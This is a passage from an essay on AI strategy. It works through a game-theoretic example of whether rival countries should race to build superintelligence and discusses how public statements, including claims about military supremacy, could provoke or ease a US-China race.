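In his example, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose you value surviving under your own country's leadership at 1, under the rival's at 0.5 and under shared influence at 0.75. If the rival is rushing, winning has an expected value of 0.5 and losing 0.2, so it is better to try to win. If the rival is holding back, rushing is still worth 0.5 but holding back is worth 0.675, so it is better to hold back too, even without a treaty.

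Telling each country that the other will certainly race can therefore cause a race. This is true only if both governments believe AI could cause extinction, because a government that sees no such risk will race whatever it expects the other to do.

American officials already talk about the race in public, so nobody can keep the idea from them. The months already lost to recognition can't be recovered, whether people now speak or stay silent. What people say next can still affect q, and they no longer have to choose between warning of the danger and keeping the race quiet. Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, and the heads of the leading companies already discuss slowing down. Axios reported that Altman said in July that he had talked about the "need" for it.

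More of the choice remains open with regard to China, which Rendall and colleagues think has not yet committed to a race to superintelligence. Carlsmith notes that discussions of AI safety often assume a lead in AI would bring permanent military supremacy, and warns that saying so could be harmful even if it is accurate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that a rival may take extreme preventive action merely because it believes American AI will be used against it. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states. An American official can warn that superintelligence might escape everyone's control without promising that the United States will use it to dominate China.
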